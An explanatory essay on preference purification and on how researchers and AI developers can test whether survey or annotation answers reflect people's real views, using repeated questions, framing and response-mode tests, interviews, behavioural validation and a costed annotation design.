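Some economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they hadn't made mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. In the best-known example, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food is most prominent on the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want the cafeteria's director to arrange the food so that customers are better off "as judged by themselves". To do that, she has to estimate what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

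Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a statistical version in 2001. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The researchers would use her answers to estimate how far she misjudges probabilities and overweights losses, then set both biases to zero and follow the preferences that remain. Models that estimate annotators' errors to infer a true preference behind their labels work similarly.

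Bernheim and Rangel claim less. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't count in evaluating it, such as the order of the food. They then rank one option above another only if the choices never conflict:

x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available

When choices conflict, Bernheim leaves the options unranked. If someone would accept anything from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is asked, he concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her.

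An analyst can narrow the range by excluding choices that rest on a misunderstanding. Americans in Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore that choice and look at what the same people do when they notice the cars. But they don't claim to have found a hidden true preference. They say they respect choices as choices, without reference to any objectives behind them.

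Infante and colleagues argue that advocates of purification assume what they need to prove. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like an ordinary man called Joe. Joe's choice of food depends on how prominently the cafeteria displays it. They argue that the position of a cream cake could affect SuperReasoner's choice too, because knowing everything about the cake doesn't tell him whether he feels like eating it, and seeing it at the front may be what makes him want it. If Joe made no error of reasoning, removing his errors won't make his choices consistent. Infante and colleagues conclude that advocates of purification picture an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, and never explain how this agent arrives at its consistent preferences.

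Purification may not need such an agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, argues that its defenders can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not to any process of reasoning inside her. Thoma likewise suggests treating purified preferences as the ones a person ought to have, given what she already wants. She then raises a problem that remains even if we grant this. Suppose someone is choosing between three flats:

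| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If she prefers whichever flat is better on more features, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. To be consistent, she has to give up at least one of these preferences. But if her desires don't determine how much extra space makes up for a longer commute, nothing determines which preference she should give up. Thoma calls it the precision fallacy to infer that, because people ought to have exact preferences, we can measure their interests exactly before they have formed such preferences. This objection is more damaging than the one about SuperReasoner, because it applies even to someone who wants help and agrees that she should be consistent.

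### Does anyone believe 63%?

The same problem arises for beliefs. Suppose a woman says the chance of a recession next year is 63%. We can test how exact her credence is by asking her to compare the chance of a recession with the chance of drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If her credence is exactly 63%, she should find a recession more likely than drawing a red ball when 62 of the balls are red, and less likely when 64 are.

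Most people couldn't do this. Someone may be sure that a recession is more likely than drawing a red ball when the bag holds 30 red balls, and less likely when it holds 70, but have no opinion about the bags in between. She doesn't think the two are equally likely for those bags either, because then one extra red ball would make her sure that red was more likely. Many philosophers would represent such a vague credence as a range, here from 30% to 70%. Unlike someone who rounds, she has no more exact belief to report.

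The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should have exact credences. The woman could be offered two bets in a row. The first loses $10 if there is a recession and wins $15 if there isn't. The second wins $15 if there is a recession and loses $10 if there isn't. The first bet loses $1.25 on average if her credence in a recession is 65%, and the second loses the same amount if it is 35%. Both credences are in her range, so it seems she may refuse both bets, even though together they would pay her $5 whether or not there was a recession.

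She could avoid this by considering the bets as a pair, which doesn't require an exact credence. Even if Elga is right about what people should believe, that doesn't show that anyone has an exact credence for a survey to find. Thoma writes about preferences, but her point applies here too.

So a recorded probability can go wrong in two ways. A report of 63% from this woman lies within her range and misleads only because it looks exact, while a report of 90% would contradict what she believes. It is harder to tell these errors apart when probabilities are extremely small, because someone who thinks only that human extinction is "very unlikely" might find both 5% and one in 15 million compatible with that.

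### Four things "what people think" can mean

If people often have no exact view before they are asked a question, it matters which fact about them the answer is supposed to match, and there are at least four candidates.

A **stable disposition** is how someone tends to answer across different occasions and reasonable formats. A captured view has to be stable in this way.

The **view that guides action** is the one that explains what a person does when her choice has consequences, such as which product she keeps using.

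A **considered judgment** is the view a person reaches after thinking the matter through. Hausman defines preference itself this way. Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after considering everything she thinks is relevant to their value.

The **endorsed answer** is the one she stands by when someone shows her that her answers conflict. Kahneman defended this standard in a 2015 email exchange with Sugden. He recalled asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had paid for, and after losing the same amount in cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes after considering the lost cash. Those asked about the cash first said yes and kept to it. Kahneman took this to mean that people saw the answer about cash as closer to what they really wanted. But when he showed people their conflicting answers about the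 disease that threatens 600 lives, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed truer. He described both observations as informal.

Sugden doubted that people are consistent about which of their answers expresses their true self. Someone might side with her cautious answer on Monday morning and her adventurous one on Friday night.

### An 87 and a 54

The four standards can lead to different conclusions about the PRISM annotator who gave the same neutral reply about Kanye West both an 87 and a 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem either suitably balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on how it struck the annotator at the time. Nobody interviewed this person, so the rest of this example is invented.

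Suppose she likes balance and dislikes evasion. If she rated the reply twenty times, she would give it about 87 half the time and about 54 the other half. When a chatbot answers her own questions like this, she gives up and tries another. After an hour's thought, she would decide that a balanced reply has to set out both sides, that this one set out neither, and that it deserves a 40. But if someone showed her the two scores, she would say that the 87 was right and that she had been impatient when she gave the 54.

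| Standard | Her view of the reply |
|---|---|
| Stable disposition | 87 or 54, depending on what comes to mind |
| View that guides action | Closer to 54 |
| Considered judgment | 40 |
| Endorsed answer | 87 |

Neither score is a mistake by the first standard, but each records only half of her view. A slider labelled "How balanced is this reply?" might produce an 87 every time and hide the other half. The 87 is misleading by the second standard, the 54 by the fourth, and both by the third. The average of her two scores, 70.5, is a rating she never gives, and it fits none of the four standards. The sceptic's argument wrongly assumes that these verdicts require her to have had a number in mind before she read the reply.

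Which standard to use depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know whether she will keep using its chatbot should care about what she does. A company deciding how its model should discuss public figures has more reason to want her considered judgment, though few will pay for the hour it takes. The endorsed answer is much cheaper to get, but the wording of the question could sway it too.

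A developer could also keep both of her scores and adapt the rule Bernheim and Rangel designed for choices. If she gave a second reply 30 and 45, the neutral reply scores higher in both moods, and the developer can train on that comparison. If she gave a third reply 70 both times, the order depends on her mood, and the developer should leave that pair out. The rule catches only conflicts that already appear in her answers. After her hour of thought, she would give the neutral reply a 40, and the second reply might then score higher.

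## How can a captured view be told from a manufactured one?

Unlike a manufactured view, a captured one should stay the same when the question is asked differently. In most tests, researchers therefore repeat the question with a change that shouldn't matter and check whether the answer changes. But people sometimes give different answers even to an identical question, so researchers need to know how often that happens before attributing a change to the format.

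### Asking the same question again

Researchers measure test-retest consistency by asking people the same question twice. If their answers match barely more often than they would by chance, few of them had a settled view.

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published political surveys with new participants. People made five choices between pairs of invented candidates, immigrants or other options, then saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. On average, they chose the same option 77% of the time.

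This figure can be turned into an error rate. Suppose everyone prefers one of the two options but reports the wrong one with probability e. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

At 75% agreement, e is 0.146, so about 15% of answers are wrong. Such errors pull the total towards 50%, because the larger side has more answers to lose. If 60% of answers favour A, the share who prefer A is

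(0.60 − 0.146) / (1 − 2 × 0.146) = 0.64

The formula assumes that everyone has a preference. But as with Converse's voters, the same agreement could arise if half the people had a firm view that they always reported and the other half tossed a coin. The coin tossers would then contribute 25 of the 60 percentage points for A. The other 35 would come from the people with a firm view, 70% of whom would prefer A. Asking each person a third time does little to distinguish the two accounts, since 62.5% of people would give the same answer all three times under either account. With four answers, 9% of people would split two and two if everyone had a preference and the same error rate, compared with 19% if half were tossing coins.

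It also assumes that the errors are independent. Someone who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look more certain than she is. People rarely notice that they have seen two invented candidates before, but an annotator might well remember a chatbot's bad joke. A gap of a week or more makes remembering less likely but also gives her time to change her mind.

Above all, asking the same question twice can't reveal a bias that affects both answers. The correction for random error always moves a result further from 50%. If a screen layout has raised support for A from 45% to 60%, correcting the 60% to 64% moves it further from the true 45%.

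Comparisons between groups need a separate error rate for each group. Suppose 80% of both groups prefer A, but people in one group give the wrong answer 5% of the time and people in the other 20%. The first group will report 77% support for A and the second 68%, although actual support is the same. When Clayton and colleagues corrected differences between groups in the eight surveys, about 5% of the differences changed direction. One survey had found Republicans more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners. After the correction, Democrats were more opposed.

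They also found a way to estimate consistency in old data with no repeated questions. They checked how often people made the same choice in pairs of questions that differed in seven features, six, five and so on, then extended the line to zero differences. In all eight surveys, the results came close to estimates made directly from repeated questions. A developer could try this with similar prompts, but it would be riskier, because one changed word in a chatbot's answer can matter more than several changed features of a candidate.

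### Changing the words or the order

To test for a framing effect, a researcher randomly gives each person one of two wordings that should mean the same thing. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the wording affected some of the answers. Each person answers only once, so no one can be influenced by remembering an earlier answer.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be learned by comparing people's choices under two wordings. Suppose 70% of people choose A when the wording favours A, and 40% choose it when the wording favours B. Assume also that nobody chooses A only when the wording favours B. Then 40% would choose A under either wording, 30% would choose B under either, and the wording sways the remaining 30%. Among the 70% with consistent answers, 57% (40 out of 70) prefer A.

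The assumption could hide a good deal. These two populations would produce exactly the same survey results:

| | Nobody moves against the wording | 10% move against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 40% | 30% |
| Always choose B | 30% | 20% |
| Choose what the wording favours | 30% | 40% |
| Choose what the wording disfavours | 0% | 10% |

In the second population, the wording determines half of the answers instead of 30%. Showing the same people both versions would reveal those whose answers move against the wording, but their first answer might influence their second.

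The experiment also can't show which option the swayed people prefer, or whether they have a real preference at all. If they have none, the 57% needs no adjustment. If they do, the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Without the assumption that the wording never pushes anyone away from the option it favors, the range widens to between 10% and 100%.

People who are easily swayed may not have the same mix of preferences as everyone else. In a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol. They suggest varying something that makes people easier to sway without changing what they want, such as time pressure. People who answer consistently only when they have enough time then give some evidence of what easily swayed people prefer.

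Finally, both wordings may mislead people in the same way. If two descriptions of a policy both leave out its cost, someone who would oppose the policy if they knew its cost will support it whichever one they read.

Researchers can test for order effects similarly, by randomly varying which question comes first or which answer appears on the left. If the results depend on the order, they partly reflect the order rather than what people think. Even if they don't, the layout that all the versions share may still affect the answers.

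### Changing the form of the answer

Another test is to have the same people respond in two modes, for example by choosing between two chatbot answers and by scoring each one separately. The same answer should win both times if the view is their own. If the winner changes more often than it does when people repeat the same task, the response mode is probably responsible.

Suppose annotators who repeat a comparison pick the same winner 80% of the time, but their scores and comparisons agree on only 65% of pairs. Let d be the share of judgments in which the annotator's usual winner depends on the response mode. If errors are independent and equally common in both modes, agreement is 80% when the usual winner is the same and 20% when it isn't:

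0.65 = 0.80 × (1 − d) + 0.20 × d

This makes d 25%. Without the repeated comparisons, a developer might have blamed the format for all 35% of the disagreements.

Tied scores have to be counted separately, because a coarse scale can hide a small preference. When scores and comparisons conflict, the test doesn't show which to trust. Agreement between them isn't conclusive either, since a habit such as favouring long answers can affect both.

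A researcher can test whether a forced choice created a preference by offering the options "equal" and "don't know" to a random half of the annotators. Suppose that without these options, 60% choose A and 40% choose B, while with them, 20% choose A, 20% choose B and 60% use one of the new options, so A no longer leads. Since the two halves should be alike, the people with no preference must have chosen A over B by about two to one when they had to pick, perhaps because A was longer.

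However, the extra options let tired people avoid choosing and, as in opinion surveys, can exclude people who have a view but lack confidence in it. Separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't judge" help with this. A follow-up question, "Which would you pick if you had to?", records any slight leaning separately from firm preferences.

### Related cases and interviews

Someone with a settled view should apply it to more than one case. If an annotator marks down a chatbot for overconfident medical advice, she will probably object to overconfident legal advice too. If her answers to several such cases show no pattern, that suggests she is judging each one by whatever catches her attention. Ghafouri and colleagues include this kind of consistency across items among their tests.

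The respondent may also have good reasons to treat the cases differently, for instance because a wrong dose can kill and a wrong filing date usually can't. The researcher can't tell from the answers alone whether she has such reasons. Consistent answers can also be misleading, because if the related questions come one after another, she may answer the later ones to match the first, as the philosophers did with the trolley cases.

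Interviews can reveal how people understood the question. *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment* (Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick, 1999) argues that people often evaluate something other than what the researcher described. They add details to a sparse question to make it real enough to answer, and ignore some in a detailed one to make it manageable. An annotator who reads "My chest hurts, what should I do?" might picture a teenager after a workout or a man of 70, and a reply that suits one could be dangerous for the other.

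Clayton and colleagues recommend cognitive debriefing, in which a small group completes a draft of the survey and then explains what each question meant to them. The researchers rewrite the questions and repeat the procedure until people understand them as intended. If someone's answer makes sense only under a reading the researchers didn't intend, the survey records their view wrongly, even if they would give the same answer every time.

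People in the choice blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, so an annotator interviewed about how she read a question may also invent her answer. Asking her to paraphrase the question before she answers it is safer than asking her to justify her answer afterwards.

### Comparing answers with behaviour

If people's answers match what they do when their choices have consequences, the answers probably reflect something that existed outside the survey. Fair comparisons are hard to find because real decisions usually depend on things researchers can't see.

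Switzerland provided an unusually good opportunity to check survey answers against real behaviour. Until 2003, some municipalities let citizens vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants could be naturalised. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant, including their age, sex, origin, education and command of the language. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) could estimate how much each detail had mattered because they knew exactly what voters had read. In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 people from the same municipalities, presenting invented applicants in five formats, and analysed the answers of those who said they had voted in such referendums.

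In the real votes, origin mattered most. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table compares the estimated effects of all the details in each survey format with their effects in the real votes:

| Survey format | Average gap | Largest gap | People who accepted every applicant |
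|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | Not possible |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |

The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet, but the researchers detected no effect of applicants' origin when they used it. They think people paid more attention when they had two applicants to compare. People who accept every applicant without much thought don't reveal which details matter to them.

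The surveys were much worse at predicting how many applicants people would reject. The two-applicant table, which came closest on the effects of the details, predicted that about 21% of the actual applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. A format can therefore show what sways people without accurately showing how strict they are. Similarly, comparisons of chatbot answers may show that users prefer polite answers, but not whether they find either answer acceptable.

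The results also depended on who answered. When Hainmueller and colleagues gave the forced-choice version to students and staff at a university in Zurich, the average gap rose to 7 points and the largest to 28. These respondents did not penalize applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. Their answers may well have been sincere, but they were a poor guide to how the municipalities had voted.

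Behaviour isn't a perfect standard either. It is the right one for finding out which view guides action, but some of the Swiss voters might have disowned their votes on reflection, given that their constitution prohibits discrimination by origin. Behaviour also depends on how a choice is presented, as the pension default shows. With chatbots, a company can see a user leave without knowing whether the cause was a bad answer, the price or a rival's new model.

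### Showing people their own contradictions

A researcher can show people where their answers conflict and let them decide what to do about it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried this with 110 people, most of them students.

Participants first saw general rules for choosing between lotteries and decided whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them. One rule was transitivity, which forbids circular preferences. Another was that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should still pick A when C is removed. Participants then chose between lotteries themselves, in questions designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had wanted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.

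The researchers also included a backwards version of each rule, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. If people obey whatever rule an experimenter shows them, they should follow the backwards ones too.

| | Six standard rules | Six backwards rules |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who wanted the rule, on average | About 85% | About 10% |
| Conflicts where they changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
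| Conflicts where they dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Conflicts they left unresolved | 37% | 33% |

In the remaining conflicts, people changed both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The figure is good evidence that people don't stand by every choice they make. Their online experiment with 500 people tested only the independence rule, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which of the two you prefer. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of conflicts, but they did so just as often for its backwards version, so many of them probably didn't understand what they were revising.

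*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. It found clear evidence that people saw violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the one about removing an option. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for removing an option, though the effects were smaller. Some of the other rules had too little data to conclude much. People had broken one of the backwards rules only seven times, for example.

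Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design made the standard rules look too attractive by setting them beside absurd ones. They left out the backwards rules and had people review all their relevant choices, including those that broke no rule. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules, such as this pair:

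| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 only a 38% chance. A standard rule therefore favours Lottery 1. But someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that she could have won €30. She may knowingly choose Lottery 2, with its slightly worse odds, to avoid that regret.

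Nearly 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that people kept their choices and ended up rejecting the rule. Intentional violations significantly outnumbered mistakes for every rule they tested except the one that favours Lottery 1.

The studies used different lotteries and definitions of a mistake, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that how people revise their answers depends partly on whether the screen draws attention to the rule or to a reason for breaking it. Asking people to revise their answers is itself a form of elicitation and needs the same checks as any other. A neutral version for annotators would show them both conflicting judgments, mix in some judgments that don't conflict, and let them answer "it depends".

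### Why consistency is not proof

An answer can pass every test of consistency and still be manufactured. In coherent arbitrariness, for example, people state prices that are consistent with one another but all depend on an arbitrary first number.

Training can also produce agreement. Annotators told to pick the longer answer whenever they are unsure will agree more often with one another and with themselves, but their labels will be a poorer measure of what they prefer. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a related effect when people labelled ambiguous videos. On a scale where 1 means identical labels and 0 means chance, agreement between annotators was 0.67 with an AI's suggestions and 0.62 without them. Agreement with the consensus of six annotators was almost the same, at 0.64 with suggestions and 0.63 without. The suggestions seem to have made people's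 labels more alike without bringing them noticeably closer to the consensus.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) is a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. One version rejects any judge that makes the labels much more consistent than people's own, because such a judge hides real variation among annotators.

The hardest case to detect is two groups that each answer consistently but interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do after her husband's death. One answer lists the offices she has to notify, and the other mostly comforts her. Annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative choose the list every time, while those who take it to mean supportive always choose the comforting answer. Both groups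 would pass tests that repeat the questions, change their order or use a second response mode.

Psychologists would say that the question lacks measurement invariance, meaning that people who hold the same view may answer it differently depending on which group they belong to. Here, everyone might agree that the list is more informative, that the other answer is kinder, and even that a chatbot should start with the kinder one. They would still disagree about which is "more helpful" if they understood the phrase differently. That problem calls for a better question, whereas a real difference in values might justify giving people different chatbots.

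Interviews can uncover such differences, and so can asking separately which answer is more informative and which is kinder. Differential item functioning, a statistical method, works on larger samples. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies it to AI models, matching them by their estimated ability to refuse harmful requests and then checking whether models from different developers still pass a particular test item at different rates. If they do, the item is measuring something besides that ability.

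A researcher could match annotators who are equally strict overall, then check whether one group still rates a particular request as more harmful. This could help interpret Li and colleagues' finding that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings. They may take harm more seriously, or they may apply the word "harmful" to more things. But if they read "harmful" more broadly in every request, matching by overall strictness would remove the difference the researcher is looking for.

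Sometimes people differ only in how they use the rating scale. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harm to disabled people, four annotators' median harm ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). A developer could rely on that ranking but shouldn't treat one annotator's 3 as equal to another's.

### Testing a batch of annotations

A developer can build most of these tests into ordinary annotation work. *SHARD* (2026), a study of safety training, had three annotators judge each pair of answers, allowed ties and paid $12 an hour. If a developer used the same setup with 1,000 pairs and 30 annotators, each person would make 100 comparisons. At two minutes per comparison, the work would take 100 hours in total and cost $1,200.

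Several precautions require almost no extra annotation time:

- Shuffle the pairs separately for each annotator, and randomly decide which answer appears on the left.
- Offer "equal" and "can't judge", and follow each with "Which would you pick if you had to?"
- Ask "Which answer is better?" in half of each person's comparisons and "Which answer is worse?" in the other half, with a random half of the annotators starting with "worse".
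- Include several pairs that involve the same value, such as caution in medical advice.

The other tests take extra time:

| Addition | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people explain the draft questions in half-hour interviews | 5 hours | $60 |
| Each annotator repeats 10 comparisons at least a week later | 10 hours | $120 |
| Each annotator scores the 20 answers from those 10 pairs, one at a time | 10 hours | $120 |
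| Each annotator reviews 10 earlier judgments, some conflicting and some not | 5 hours | $60 |

Together they add $360, or 30%, plus staff time to run the interviews and analyse the results. Half of the annotators should do the scoring before the repeated comparisons and half after, since either task could influence the other, and the review comes last.

The 300 repeated comparisons show how often answers change when the format stays the same. If the scores disagree with the comparisons much more often than that, the response mode is affecting the answers. The developer can test the effect of wording by checking whether some kind of answer, such as the longer one, wins more often when the question says "better" than when it says "worse". If a pair's winner changes with the format, leaving the pair out of training or asking about its qualities separately is safer than taking a majority vote.

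Three hundred repeats would measure an agreement rate of 75% to within about 5 points either way, which puts the error rate between roughly 11% and 18%. The range would be wider if some annotators are much more consistent than others. Ten repeats are far too few to judge one person, and a company that dismissed annotators on this basis would mostly be dismissing them for bad luck. An annotator who repeats her own answer 75% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of matching on nine or ten of the ten repeats, and about a one in thirteen chance of matching on five or fewer.

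None of this compares the answers with behaviour. To do that, the developer could let some users try two models for a few weeks and see which one they keep using. The cost would depend mostly on the product.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing is expensive and say that nobody yet knows how little testing would be enough. If the developer can afford only one paid addition, it should be the repeated comparisons, which add 10% to the cost. Without them, the developer can't tell an effect of the format from ordinary variation in people's answers.
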